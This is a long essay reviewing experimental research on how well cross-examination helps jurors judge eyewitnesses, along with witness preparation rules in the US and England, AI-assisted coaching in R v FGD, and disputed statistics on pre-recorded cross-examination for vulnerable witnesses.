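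In 1981 Wells and Leippe found that a cross-examiner can make jurors' judgments worse by exposing genuine mistakes. They staged a theft and cross-examined 48 witnesses, partly about trivial details of the scene. The examiner let some witnesses' wrong answers pass and told others that their answers contradicted police records. Exposing the errors lowered belief in mistaken witnesses from 71% to 58%, but it lowered belief in accurate witnesses from 75% to 38%. Jurors' d′, a measure of how well they told accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, fell from about 0.1 to −0.5.

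The jurors were being reasonable, since a person who misremembers the room may well have misremembered the thief too. But in this experiment, witnesses who remembered peripheral details well were slightly worse at identifying the thief, perhaps because they had spent less time looking at the thief's face. A lawyer may therefore discredit Ruth for misremembering the colour of the bakery's awning when she got it wrong because she was watching the burglar.

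Questions about viewing conditions are more useful. Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel (1981) varied how long the thief was in view and whether the thief wore a disguise or interacted with the witness. Among witnesses who picked someone out, 33% were right under the worst conditions, 50% under intermediate conditions and 74% under the best. After watching a cross-examination that covered these conditions, mock jurors believed 62%, 66% and 77% of the witnesses, respectively, so belief rose with accuracy but by much less.

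Jurors adjusted for the view mainly when the witness was less confident. They believed 47% of the less confident witnesses who had a poor view and 76% of those who had a good one. Among confident witnesses, they believed 76% of those with a poor view and 78% of those with a good one. Daniel's lawyer may therefore gain something by asking Ruth about the street lamp if she is hesitant, but very little if she is sure of herself.

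This experiment slightly understates how much such questions could help jurors. The researchers showed jurors equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses from each viewing condition, so putting more trust in witnesses who had a good view could not make the jurors more accurate. It would help in a real court, where a witness who had a good view is more likely to make a correct identification. Within any one viewing condition, however, the jurors could barely tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

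Critics complained that research assistants, rather than lawyers, had questioned the witnesses in earlier experiments. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor (1989) responded by holding mock trials in a courtroom in Kingston, Ontario. Experienced lawyers and advanced law students conducted the direct examination, cross-examination and re-examination of 16 witnesses to a staged crime. Half of the witnesses had identified an innocent person. Each of 178 students then watched one recorded trial and gave a verdict. They convicted 68% of the time when the witness was right and 70% of the time when the witness was wrong, and the questioners' experience made no significant difference.

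This shows that jurors can fail to recognise a mistaken witness even after professional questioning. But every juror saw a cross-examination, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have done better or worse without one.

### Flaws in the identification procedure

A cross-examiner can also question how the police obtained an identification. The "foils", the innocent people in the lineup with the suspect, may look nothing like the culprit. The officer may fail to warn the witness that the culprit might be absent, or may show everyone together instead of one at a time. *How Effective Are the Cross-Examination and Expert Testimony Safeguards?* (Devenport, Stinson and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which 800 mock jurors watched a videotaped trial that included information about the lineup. The jurors were sensitive to poorly chosen foils but only minimally sensitive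 to biased instructions or presentation. Expert testimony made them more sensitive only to biased instructions.

Jurors may hear about biased instructions and not realise how much they matter. Cutler and Penrod describe an experiment in which the culprit was absent from the lineup, and 33% of witnesses given fair instructions identified an innocent person, compared with 78% of those given biased ones. When Wells asked students to predict these results from a description of the procedure, they guessed 18% and 16% respectively. A lawyer could get an officer to admit giving biased instructions without changing such jurors' minds. However, Devenport and colleagues' experiment measures jurors' sensitivity to this kind of bias rather than their ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

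An officer can also influence a witness after the identification by telling her that she chose correctly. A meta-analysis of this "feedback effect" found that 6% of mistaken witnesses were very confident without such feedback, compared with about 29% of those who received it. In an experiment by Smalarz and Wells (2014), evaluators believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback. They told the two groups apart far better than jurors in the older studies did. When witnesses had received feedback, evaluators believed about 63% of each group.

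Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested whether cross-examination could repair this damage. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport, then asked them to identify him from photographs. Half of the students saw a lineup without him, and the procedure encouraged everyone to choose somebody. The experimenter then told half of the witnesses, "Good job! You got the guy."

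A different experimenter questioned each witness on camera. The cross-examination asked whether anyone had commented on the identification. If so, it asked whether the comment might have changed the witness's account of her certainty, her view and her attention. Finally, the experimenter told the witness that research had found such effects in other people and asked whether the same thing might have happened to her. Another 128 people each watched four witnesses, but only half of these evaluators saw the cross-examinations. The published percentages give these values of d′:

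| Feedback to witness | What evaluators saw | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct examination only | 66% | 36% | 0.77 |
| None | Direct and cross-examination | 75% | 30% | 1.20 |
| "You got the guy" | Direct examination only | 64% | 53% | 0.28 |
| "You got the guy" | Direct and cross-examination | 72% | 61% | 0.30 |

Under cross-examination, every witness who had received feedback acknowledged it, and 92% eventually conceded that it might have affected them. A lawyer would count this as a success, but it did not help evaluators tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people may not know how much damage feedback does. Evaluators may also have taken the feedback as evidence that the witness was right, since someone who apparently knew the answer had confirmed her choice.

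Witnesses who denied that feedback had affected their certainty reported about as much certainty as those who admitted that it might have. A witness probably cannot tell whether praise influenced her, so asking her about it on cross-examination is not much help.

Among witnesses who received no feedback, d′ was higher with cross-examination than without it. This is weak support for Wigmore, because no effect of cross-examination in the experiment was statistically significant. Cross-examination also barely challenged these witnesses, who only confirmed that nobody had told them anything and rated their confidence again. The experiment tested just one line of questioning and, with only 64 evaluators in each group, could have missed a modest benefit.

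A recording of a witness's early police interviews may help jurors more than later cross-examination does. In the experiment reported in *Effect of viewing the interview and identification process on juror perceptions* (Reardon and Fisher, 2011), all the mock jurors saw a witness's direct examination and cross-examination. Some also saw video of the police interviews in which the witness had first described the culprit and tried to identify him, and they were better at telling accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. Such a recording can show hesitation that praise or trial preparation later removes. But Kulak and Smalarz found in 2022 that watching an officer steer a witness could itself make viewers more inclined to believe her.

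### Lying witnesses in front of a jury

Wigmore's claim is often said to apply mainly to liars, and Greathouse tested it on them. She sent 106 students on a scavenger hunt, each with a partner who secretly worked for her. In some hunts the partner pocketed a wallet in front of the student. The students then testified about whether the partner had taken it, some truthfully and some falsely on Greathouse's instructions. Those who convinced enough jurors could enter a raffle for $100 prizes.

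Some witnesses faced no cross-examination. For the rest, the cross-examiner's one damaging fact was that a security camera showed the witness and the partner standing beside the wallet. The cross-examiner either opened with this fact, as trial manuals recommend, or held it until the end, as in the police-interview experiments on the strategic use of evidence. Liars were more uncomfortable when it came at the end (5.65 on a nine-point scale, against 3.92) and less often had an explanation ready. But when 419 members of the public watched the testimony in a mock trial, neither kind of cross-examination made them any better at judging who was truthful.

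The damaging fact was a poor test of honesty because truthful witnesses had also stood beside the wallet. It could embarrass a liar without contradicting the lie, whereas the letter Russell used against Pigott contradicted his testimony. Greathouse's result is therefore good evidence that surprise alone does not help jurors, but weak evidence about how they would respond to a real contradiction.

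In the experiment, the research assistant who played the witnesses' own lawyer could sometimes spot false accusers and rated them as more dishonest than true ones, but the assistant who cross-examined the witnesses could not tell the difference. The first assistant had spent about ten minutes preparing each witness and had heard their stories before they rehearsed. However, only one assistant played each part, so the result may just reflect their individual abilities.

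### Experts and innuendo

When the witness is an expert, jurors may need a cross-examiner to explain what is wrong with the science. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on cross-examination for this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), its leading decision on scientific evidence. Austin (2013) tested that reliance in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, using a mock trial in which an expert relied on an intelligence test. In some versions the test gave inconsistent scores, and in some the psychologist who administered it already expected a particular result. Well-informed questioning by either a lawyer or a judge did not help jurors recognise either flaw. *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports the same result for 192 mock jurors, probably from the same experiment.

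Lawyers may not ask the right questions anyway. When Austin gave 95 of them a written summary of such a case, they rated the inconsistent test as worse science but did not write questions to expose the inconsistency. But in 2015, Austin and Kovera reported that well-informed cross-examination helped mock jurors notice that an expert's study had no control group (a comparison group that did not receive the treatment). That flaw is probably easier to grasp than an unreliable test, because a lawyer can simply ask how the expert knows that the people treated wouldn't have got better without the treatment.

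A lawyer can also damage an expert's credibility without exposing any flaw. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) gave 105 people a rape trial to read. In one version the cross-examiner asked an expert, "Isn't it true that your work is poorly regarded by your colleagues?" The question lowered the expert's credibility even when the expert denied the claim, or when the other side objected and the lawyer withdrew the question. A similar question, about whether the complainant had accused other men of rape, did not lower her credibility. Greathouse suggests that jurors may expect lawyers to attack a complainant and therefore discount the attack.

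Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, offer an explanation for the power of innuendo. In ordinary conversation, people do not usually ask such a pointed question without a reason, so listeners assume that the questioner has evidence. A lawyer could ask any expert the question about colleagues, so jurors could not use it to tell a good expert from a bad one. The false suggestion about the thief's jacket is different because the witness's reply depends partly on what she remembers.

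### Missing evidence and missing deliberation

Trial lawyers can fairly object that most of these experiments leave out the evidence they find most useful. A student who watches a staged theft has no grudge against the thief, no deal with prosecutors and no phone records. The lawyers in Kingston were experienced, but they had little to use against a bystander with nothing to hide. The jurors might have judged the witnesses' accuracy much better if the lawyers had been able to produce evidence like the car park receipt.

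Exposing more contradictions would not necessarily help jurors, because a contradiction helps them discriminate only if mistaken or lying witnesses are more likely to be caught in it than accurate ones. In an experiment by Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995), mock jurors were less likely to convict when cross-examination revealed that an eyewitness had contradicted himself about central details of the event. They paid less attention to contradictions about minor details. The experiment could not show whether the jurors' doubts were correct, and an honest witness can be inconsistent about important things too. Wells and Leippe's examiner exposed real contradictions from police records, and this made jurors worse at recognising accurate witnesses.

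The lawyers' objection is therefore stronger for suspected liars than for the honest but mistaken eyewitnesses Epstein wrote about. Police and prosecutors do drop some cases after finding that the identified person could not have committed the crime. That removes some mistaken witnesses before trial, but those who remain may be just as hard for jurors to recognise as mistaken.

The mock jurors in the experiments by Greathouse and by Lebensfeld and Smalarz also did not deliberate. Deliberation can help if jurors make different mistakes. If 12 jurors' errors were independent and they averaged their impressions, their combined d′ would be √12, or about 3.5, times that of one juror. The d′ of 0.35 that Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson found after leading questions would rise to about 1.2. But a d′ of 0.02 would rise only to 0.07, and the −0.5 in Wells and Leippe's experiment would fall to about −1.8,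 because pooling also strengthens an error that jurors share.

Jurors who watch the same witness probably share many errors. In the calculator experiment, jurors' impressions of a witness's confidence accounted for half of the variation in whether they believed her, but were unrelated to her accuracy. If all twelve jurors find a mistaken witness confident, they can easily persuade one another to believe her.

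A real jury seems to have relied on witnesses' confidence in Minnesota in 1993. Three bank tellers testified that Shaun Deckinga, a carpenter, had robbed their banks, and all said they were positive or sure. The jurors also heard that while Deckinga was in jail, a man who looked just like the robber in the other banks' photographs had committed another robbery. They convicted Deckinga of two robberies and told a newspaper they had done so because the tellers seemed so sure. Soon afterwards, police arrested Jerome Clepper, who confessed to the robberies, and Deckinga went free.

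## Preparing witnesses for cross-examination

Preparation is one possible reason a witness becomes more confident before trial without remembering anything more. Someone preparing Ruth for Daniel's lawyer could explain the process, including who asks questions first and that the lawyer may call her a liar. They could cross-examine her for practice about an unrelated, invented case of a stolen bicycle. Or they could rehearse her actual testimony about the bakery, using the questions Daniel's lawyer will probably ask. American lawyers may do all three. English lawyers may explain the process and, under strict conditions, arrange the practice, but they may not rehearse her testimony.

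### Rehearsal in the United States

The American Bar Association's ethics opinion *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023) treats preparation as part of a lawyer's job, and failing to prepare a witness can be misconduct. Lawyers may ask a witness what she is likely to say, tell her what other witnesses will probably say, go through documents with her and identify likely lines of cross-examination. Preparation "may include the rehearsal of testimony" under the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of American law quoted in New York Legal Ethics' *England & U.S.* Lawyers may also suggest words that make the witness's meaning clearer.

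A lawyer preparing a witness may not help her lie. The lawyer can tell her that "I do not recall" is a proper answer when it is true, but cannot tell her, "The less you recall the better." The American Bar Association acknowledges that nobody has definitively resolved how far a lawyer may script truthful testimony, and it cites a federal court in Illinois that did not regard question-and-answer scripts as prohibited coaching.

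Even honest help with wording can change what jurors hear. If Ruth says "I'm pretty sure it was Daniel", the prosecutor may suggest "I recognised Daniel" as a clearer way to put it. Ruth may accept this in good faith, but the jury will no longer hear her doubt. Many American witnesses also spend hours with a lawyer before the trial, although the Supreme Court assumed in *Perry v. Leeke* that questioning works better when a witness has not consulted one immediately beforehand.

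### The English ban on coaching

The leading English case, *R v Momodou* (2005), arose from a major disturbance at an immigration detention centre in 2002. The prosecution relied largely on officers employed by Group 4, which ran the centre, and some had attended training arranged by the company's solicitors. The training included a mock exercise that closely resembled the real case, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025). Counsel's *Within boundaries* adds that the witnesses trained together. The trial judge condemned the training in front of the jury, which still convicted Henry Momodou. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but prohibited witness coaching in criminal cases.

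The Court of Appeal's later judgment in *R v FGD* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. English law already discouraged witnesses from discussing their evidence with one another, because one might adjust her account to fit another's. The judges thought training carried the same risk, even when the trainer knew nothing about the case. An honest witness might shift her emphasis towards a version she thought was better remembered, and a dishonest one "will very rapidly calculate how his testimony may be 'improved'".

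The *Momodou* judges welcomed familiarisation, which means explaining the courtroom, the order of events and the role of each person there. The Bar Council's *Witness Preparation* (2005), guidance for barristers last reviewed in November 2025, also allows mock cross-examination if its facts do not resemble those of any case in which the witness is likely to testify. A barrister must refuse to take part if the exercise might give the testimony "a specious quality". When an outside agency trains witnesses for a criminal trial, its trainers must know nothing about the disputed events and must stop any discussion of the case, according to *Guidance on witness familiarisation in criminal trials* (2005), The Independent's law report on *Momodou*.

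*Witness Familiarisation* (Pender, 2021), a paper for New Zealand's Chief Victims Advisor, describes how a course that met such standards survived a challenge in *R v Salisbury*. A nurse was accused of attempting to murder patients, and several prosecution witnesses had attended the course, which their hospital trust had arranged. The judge let them testify because the barrister who taught it had forbidden collusion and used none of the facts of the case.

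The English rules do not completely prevent a witness from adjusting her account. The Bar Council sees nothing improper in drawing her attention to evidence that conflicts with what she says. If Ruth learns before the trial that a phone record contradicts her on the time of the break-in, she can change the time without anyone suggesting an answer, whether she is correcting an honest mistake or changing a lie to fit the record.

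### A witness who prepared with AI

Witnesses can now use AI tools to rehearse without a lawyer. In *R v FGD*, the complainant in a rape trial had asked an AI tool for help preparing for court. It produced a summary of the complainant's account and 24 likely questions from the defence, with suggested answers. Its output also included a promise to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The defence learned of this only because the judge ordered a download of the complainant's phone during the trial. The judge then halted the case, ruling that a fair trial had become impossible.

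In June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, although it treated the material as coaching. The complainant's direct examination was a police interview that, as far as the court knew, took place years before the coaching, so only the answers in cross-examination were suspect. The court also noted that human coaches usually leave no full record of what they suggested, whereas here the jury could see everything the tool had written.

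The early recording is a safeguard because jurors can compare it with the later answers. The court's confidence that jurors will correctly allow for coaching is harder to justify. In Lebensfeld and Smalarz's experiment, evaluators heard witnesses admit that someone had praised their choice of suspect, but this did not help the evaluators tell which witnesses were accurate. Praise for an identification differs from a list of suggested answers, but this complainant received both encouragement and answers.

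Permitted preparation can also count against an honest witness. *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that cross-examiners sometimes ask about professional familiarisation, hoping to make a judge wary of a polished performance. The firm expects them to start asking about AI too.

### How a briefing can make a mistaken witness more convincing

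In *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981) tested the effect of preparation on witnesses whose accuracy they knew. They staged a theft in front of 80 people and showed them a picture lineup, which did not always include the thief. A "prosecutor" then briefed half of the witnesses who had identified the thief and half of those who had identified an innocent person, advising them to rehearse answers to questions they might face in cross-examination.

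The researchers showed 152 mock jurors the cross-examinations of 20 accurate witnesses and 18 mistaken ones, half of each group briefed beforehand. The briefing made mistaken witnesses more confident and more believable, though it could not have changed how well they had seen the thief. A witness who prepares an answer to "How can you be sure?" has to think of reasons for being sure, and those reasons may convince her as well as the jury.

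The effect of preparation on witnesses' confidence matters because jurors rely heavily on confidence. Suppose that accurate witnesses average 7 on a ten-point scale of confidence and mistaken ones average 5, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Then d′, the difference between the averages in standard deviations, is 1, and a juror who trusted the more confident of two witnesses, one accurate and one mistaken, would choose correctly about 76% of the time. If preparation raised only the mistaken witnesses' average, to 6.5, d′ would fall to 0.25 and the juror would be right about 57% of the time. If it raised both averages equally, d′ would not change, but jurors who did not allow for the preparation would believe more mistaken witnesses.

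With only 9 or 10 witnesses in each group, the experiment was too small to establish how large the effect usually is. It tested rehearsal of actual testimony, which is ordinary practice in America, so it provides little evidence about rehearsing with an invented bicycle theft.

### Guidance and practice for honest witnesses

Familiarisation may make honest witnesses more accurate. Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012), in *Evidence in Court*, had 60 adults observe a crime and then face cross-examination by a practising barrister in a mock courtroom. Half of them first read a booklet about cross-examination. It warned that a question might have several parts, and advised readers not to agree with a suggestion unless it was true. The barrister put the questions in complex language to half of the witnesses and in simpler language to the rest. The researchers' own briefing on the study, reprinted in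 *Aipol Police Journal March 2023* (2023), gives these averages for each witness:

| | Correct answers, simple questions | Correct answers, complex questions | Errors, simple questions | Errors, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No booklet | 24.67 | 23.13 | 4.33 | 6.00 |
| Booklet | 26.87 | 25.60 | 3.20 | 3.60 |

Overall, people who read the booklet made about a third fewer errors. Simpler wording had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Booklet readers asked for clarification about 20 times in total, compared with about twice among those who hadn't read it. People generally answered the rephrased questions accurately.

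That part of the benefit depended on a cooperative lawyer, because the barrister was told to rephrase a question whenever a witness was confused. A real cross-examiner may cut the witness off or repeat the question in equally convoluted language, and the witness then needs the judge to step in. The booklet also did not stop people from giving a single answer to a question with several parts.

In a later study of tag questions, Gous and Wheatcroft showed people a video of a hit-and-run. Before cross-examination, some received a guidance booklet, others had a conversation designed to build rapport, and a control group had no preparation. Neither the booklet nor the conversation increased accurate answers. With about 20 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Wheatcroft and Ellison found. Together, the two results make a modest benefit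 plausible for adults but do not establish it.

O'Neill and Zajac had children practise answering cross-examination-style questions about an unrelated topic and gave them feedback on their answers. The children were then somewhat less likely to give way when an interviewer challenged their accounts of a real event. This fits the evidence that young children often give way to please an adult even though they still remember the truth, because practice teaches them that they are allowed to disagree with one.

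Preparation can also make testifying less distressing. In a 2018 New Zealand study that Pender cites, few victims of sexual violence had been properly prepared, but those who had been prepared felt more in control. This is a reason to offer preparation even if it does not affect the accuracy of testimony.

### Whether mistaken and lying witnesses benefit too

A witness who learns to hold firm under cross-examination may also stick to mistaken answers. If preparation halves the chance that a witness will change an answer when challenged, and does so equally for right and wrong answers, it also halves any loss or gain in accuracy that the challenges would have caused.

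In Wade and Spearing's first experiment, such preparation would have left accuracy at about 71% instead of 65%. But if witnesses started at 40% and changed their answers at the same rates, the challenge would raise their accuracy to about 59%. With the same preparation, it would rise only to about 50%. A study in which most answers start out right will therefore show a benefit even if preparation makes people hold on to wrong answers as firmly as right ones. The same problem arises when developers train an AI model to withstand a questioner.

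Preparation helps selectively if it protects correct answers from a challenge more than it protects wrong ones. Wheatcroft and Ellison's results cannot show whether it does. Their witnesses made mistakes, but they answered each question for the first time under cross-examination, so they had no earlier answers to keep or abandon. Neither that experiment nor Gous and Wheatcroft's set out to compare honest witnesses with liars, or correct identifications with mistaken ones. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay did include witnesses who had identified the wrong person, and briefing those witnesses helped them convince jurors.

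Still, some advice is less likely to help a lying or mistaken witness. Telling Ruth to ask when she doesn't understand a question helps her report what she remembers, and telling her not to guess may lead her to admit a doubt. Neither tip would help her explain the car-park receipt if she were lying. Telling her to stick to her story is riskier, because a mistaken witness can follow that advice as easily as an accurate one.

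Rehearsal is especially dangerous with liars because it can show them the evidence before they commit to a story. If an American prosecutor knows about the receipt and asks Ruth about it in the office, she has weeks to decide that her son borrowed the car. This can happen even if the prosecutor suspects nothing and suggests no answer. But the same meeting might lead an honest Ruth to correct a mistaken date, or lead the prosecutor to doubt her and drop the case. Practice on an unrelated case, such as a bicycle theft, is much less likely to reveal the evidence, which is a good argument for the English rule.

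A ban on coaching restrains lawyers more than dishonest witnesses, who can rehearse at home with a friend or an AI tool. An honest witness who follows the rules may therefore arrive less prepared than a dishonest one. Access to lawful training is also uneven. According to the University of Leeds' 2009–10 project *Exploring the Influence of Courtroom Questioning and Pre-Trial Preparation on Eyewitness Accuracy*, growing numbers of police officers and expert witnesses were by then taking courses on cross-examination, whereas Pender notes that private training is not typically available to victims of crime.

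In *Witness assistance and familiarisation in England and Wales*, Wheatcroft (2017) accepts that familiarisation can help but argues that courts should improve their questioning rather than leave witnesses to cope with poor questions. Plainer questions would help witnesses say what they remember without giving them practice in resisting challenges.

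## Protective measures for vulnerable witnesses

A court can make cross-examination easier for a witness by changing how it takes place. English law calls these changes special measures, and most come from the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. They are for children, for adults whose disability or mental disorder would reduce the quality of their evidence, and for frightened witnesses, including adults who report sexual offences. Ruth would probably have to testify without them. But suppose her nine-year-old nephew Sam was staying with her on the night of the burglary and also saw a man at the bakery window. Sam would be eligible because of his age.

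### Setting, wording and questioner

A screen hides Daniel from Sam, while the judge, jury and lawyers can still see Sam. A live video link lets Sam testify from another room or building. These measures change the setting, but the lawyer can still ask the same questions. In the police-station experiment, most of the 5- and 6-year-olds changed an answer even though there was no defendant and the interviewer was pleasant, so a screen probably leaves much of the pressure in place. Baroness Newlove, then Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, says in the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that her own children testified by video and that their treatment in the room still traumatises them.

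An intermediary is a communication specialist who advises the court on what a witness can understand. At a ground rules hearing, the judge and lawyers agree in advance how the lawyers will question the witness. They might replace "You didn't see his face, did you, because it was dark?" with "Was it dark?" and "Could you see the man's face?" Such changes address most confusing question forms. They do less to reduce the pressure to agree, because a child can understand "The man wasn't Daniel" and may still agree just because an adult said it.

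The Barnahus ("children's house") model began in Iceland in 1998. Details vary by country, but typically a specially trained interviewer, rather than a lawyer, questions the child in a child-friendly building while the lawyers watch from another room and pass on their questions. Most of the children in Righarts and colleagues' study went back to their original answers when a new interviewer simply asked for the truth, which gives some reason to expect more accurate answers under this model. However, the defence loses control of the pace and tone of the questioning, which matters if the lawyer wants a lying witness to commit to a story before seeing the evidence against it.

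The criminologist Katrin Hohl told the same committee that Barnahus is widely used in Scandinavia and Germany, but that the UK has only one such centre, the Lighthouse in London.

### A section 28 case from interview to playback

Section 28 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 allows lawyers to cross-examine a witness before the trial, with the jury watching a recording later. Three Crown Courts began piloting this in 2013. By November 2020 every Crown Court offered it to children and other vulnerable witnesses, and by September 2022 they also offered it to adults who report sexual or modern slavery offences.

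In the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the barrister John Riley explains that a police officer first records an interview with a vulnerable witness. The officer uses the interview to investigate the crime, and the prosecution plays it to the jury as the witness's direct examination. Mary Prior, who both prosecutes and defends, told the committee that this double purpose makes it almost impossible to conduct the interview well. Officers may question a child for an hour or more about something a lawyer could cover in 15 minutes.

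The prosecution then asks a judge to allow pre-recorded cross-examination under section 28, usually at an early hearing in the Crown Court. If the judge agrees, Daniel's lawyer submits a list of questions for Sam. The judge and both lawyers go through the list at the ground rules hearing, with advice from an intermediary if Sam has one.

On the day of the recording, Sam usually sits in a side room at the court and sees the lawyers on a screen. The jury is not present. The prosecutor may ask Sam some extra questions first, and can often find useful ones, but not every prosecutor asks any. If Sam's prosecutor doesn't, Daniel's lawyer is the first to question him. The prosecutor can re-examine Sam afterwards. The judge and lawyers check the recording, and the jury sees it after watching the police interview. Sam normally does not have to attend the trial.

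Jurors see a recorded witness differently from how they would see the same witness in court. Riley pointed out that a recorded witness looks at the lawyer on the screen because there is no jury to look at, whereas a defendant who testifies appears live and faces the jurors.

Recording brings cross-examination forward. Seaton, Christmas and Jones (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of Pre-recorded Cross Examination for Vulnerable & Intimidated Witnesses*, found that recorded cross-examination took place on average 175 days after a case reached the Crown Court, while trials in cases without section 28 began after 334 days. These figures exclude the police investigation and cover cases that reached the court between 2019 and 2023. The wait has probably grown since. Chris Hartley, a senior prosecutor, told the Justice Committee in 2025 that the original plan was to record within about six to eight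 weeks of the early hearing, but that it could now take a year if the defendant was not in custody, with the trial perhaps a year after that.

### Two studies of verdicts

Many lawyers suspect that jurors find a recording less persuasive than a live witness. Cheryl Thomas, who leads jury research at University College London, examined 28,793 charges in section 28 cases from June 2016 to June 2023. Forbes Solicitors' summary of her results, *As I suspected prerecorded evidence a cause for concern* (2024), reports that juries convicted on 61% of charges when the cross-examination was recorded and 70% when it was not. For most rape offences, the conviction rate was about 20% lower with recorded cross-examination. Juries also failed to reach a verdict more often (2.3%, compared with 0.7%).

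The 2025 evaluation, by three Ministry of Justice analysts, reached a different conclusion. Courts began offering section 28 to adult complainants at different times, so the analysts could compare courts that had started with courts that had not, and each court with its own earlier record. For each court and month, they calculated the share of jury trials that used section 28 and the share that ended in a conviction. They then adjusted for differences between courts, the trend over time, and the proportions of adult and child sexual offences.

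The study estimates that moving from no section 28 cases to only section 28 cases would raise the conviction rate by 0.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 7.5, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. For sexual offences alone, the estimate is a rise of 0.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 4.3. If the model is sound, a fall of 10 points in those cases is very unlikely, but the study did not analyse rape separately.

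In an earlier evaluation of the pilot, about half of 200 section 28 cases ended in conviction, as did about half of 200 other cases, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament (2023). With samples that small, chance alone could hide a difference of nearly 10 percentage points.

### Why the two studies disagree

Thomas counted the verdict on each charge separately, whereas the ministry counted a case as a conviction if the jury found the defendant guilty of any charge. Suppose juries convict nine defendants who each face one charge, and acquit a tenth of all 21 charges against him. The conviction rate is 90% by case but 30% by charge.

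Thomas objects that the ministry's method hides acquittals. She told the Law Gazette that if a jury convicts on one rape charge and acquits on nine, the ministry does not count the nine. By her reckoning, the study excluded more than 80% of verdicts, because it had about 2,000 cases and she had over 11,000 verdicts. The ministry kept those cases but combined all the verdicts in each one into a single outcome. If jurors who watch a recording convict on fewer charges but still convict on at least one, only Thomas's method will detect the change.

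At the committee's hearing in September 2025, the MP Linsey Farnsworth identified another problem with counting by case. If four complainants use section 28 and a fifth does not, and the jury convicts only on the fifth's charge, the study would count this as a conviction in a section 28 case. Alex Wilks, the ministry's analyst, thought this was right but promised to check. Such cases would make a real effect of section 28 harder to detect.

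Verdicts counted by charge are not all independent, because those in the same case come from the same jury and often depend on the same witness. Hohl (2025), in *Written Submission to the UK Parliament's Justice Select Committee*, criticises Thomas for ignoring this and for not testing statistical significance. The first criticism is important because a few cases with many charges could distort the totals. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap. Even if 11,000 verdicts were equivalent to only 2,000 independent ones, the standard error of the 61% figure would be about 1.1 percentage points, and the gap is 9.

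The more serious difficulty is selection. Witnesses who use section 28 may be more frightened or find it harder to communicate, and their cases may depend more heavily on their word. Juries might convict less often in such cases regardless of how the witness testified. Some witnesses may also decide not to withdraw because section 28 is available, which would bring cases to trial that would otherwise have collapsed. Judges also refuse some applications, and the ministry told the committee that it does not record how many.

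Thomas compared cases within types of offence, but Seaton and colleagues note that she did not appear to adjust for when or where the trial took place. In their own model, the general conviction rate fell by about 4 points over the study period, while the use of section 28 grew. Some of the gap Thomas found may therefore reflect the date of the trial rather than the recording.

The ministry's raw figures show that unadjusted comparisons can mislead. In sexual offence cases as a whole, the conviction rate was higher with section 28 (64.0%) than without it (60.4%). But juries convict more often when the alleged victim is a child, and child cases made up 70% of the cases with section 28 and only 44% of those without it. Among child cases, the rate was lower with section 28 (67.9% against 70.0%), and among adult cases it was slightly higher (54.8% against 53.0%).

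The ministry's design reduces the selection problem because officials assigned most courts a starting date by region, not by the strength of their cases. Some selection remains because the model relied on how many cases used section 28, which still depended on witnesses and judges. The study also covered only a short period for adult complainants in most courts, since 57 of the 69 began offering them section 28 in May 2022 or later and the study only included cases received by early September.

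Hohl concluded in May 2025 that neither study could settle the question. In September she and Thomas still disagreed, even about what the data contained. Hohl and the ministry said the records show whether a case used section 28, but not which charges it applied to. Thomas said this was incorrect and that she had used the same data. Wilks replied that Thomas had not published her method.

The ministry's study is better evidence about cause. Its results make it unlikely that section 28 has a large effect on whether defendants in sexual offence cases are convicted of any offence, but they do not rule out an effect on individual charges or on rape verdicts. An experiment could avoid the selection problem. Thomas told the committee in 2023 that she planned one in which real juries would watch the same case with or without section 28.

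For now, average conviction rates are a poor basis for advising a particular witness. Kama Melly, a barrister, told the committee that some judges make complainants sign a statement acknowledging that section 28 might lower the chance of conviction. But a complainant who would freeze in front of a jury may have a better chance with a recording.

### Accuracy and the quality of answers

A lower conviction rate does not show that section 28 makes trials less accurate. Suppose that 70 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that juries who see live witnesses convict 60 of them and 10 of the 30 innocent defendants. If juries who see recordings convict 58 guilty and 3 innocent defendants, the conviction rate falls from 70% to 61%, but the number of wrong verdicts also falls, from 20 to 15. If they convict 51 guilty and 10 innocent defendants, the rate again falls to 61%, but only because nine more guilty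 people go free. Accuracy could also improve or worsen without any change in the conviction rate.

Researchers know less about whether special measures lead to better answers. The ministry's earlier study of section 28 for adults found that witnesses thought it improved their evidence. But Thomas told the Justice Committee in 2023 that the researchers had interviewed only about 13 witnesses, and witnesses cannot easily judge their own accuracy. Experiments that varied the delay before children's cross-examination had mixed results, so holding it earlier may not improve answers much.

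The case for changing the questions is stronger, since confusing wording makes both adults and children less accurate. Fogliati's results with an alternative form of cross-examination also suggest that courts can soften the questioning and still expose lies, at least those told by children in a laboratory.

Henry, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, report that children resisted a barrister's challenges better with an intermediary's help. The experiment was mainly a trial of a new research method, so its result needs to be replicated. Greater resistance also doesn't guarantee accuracy because, as with preparation, children may hold to wrong answers as well as right ones.

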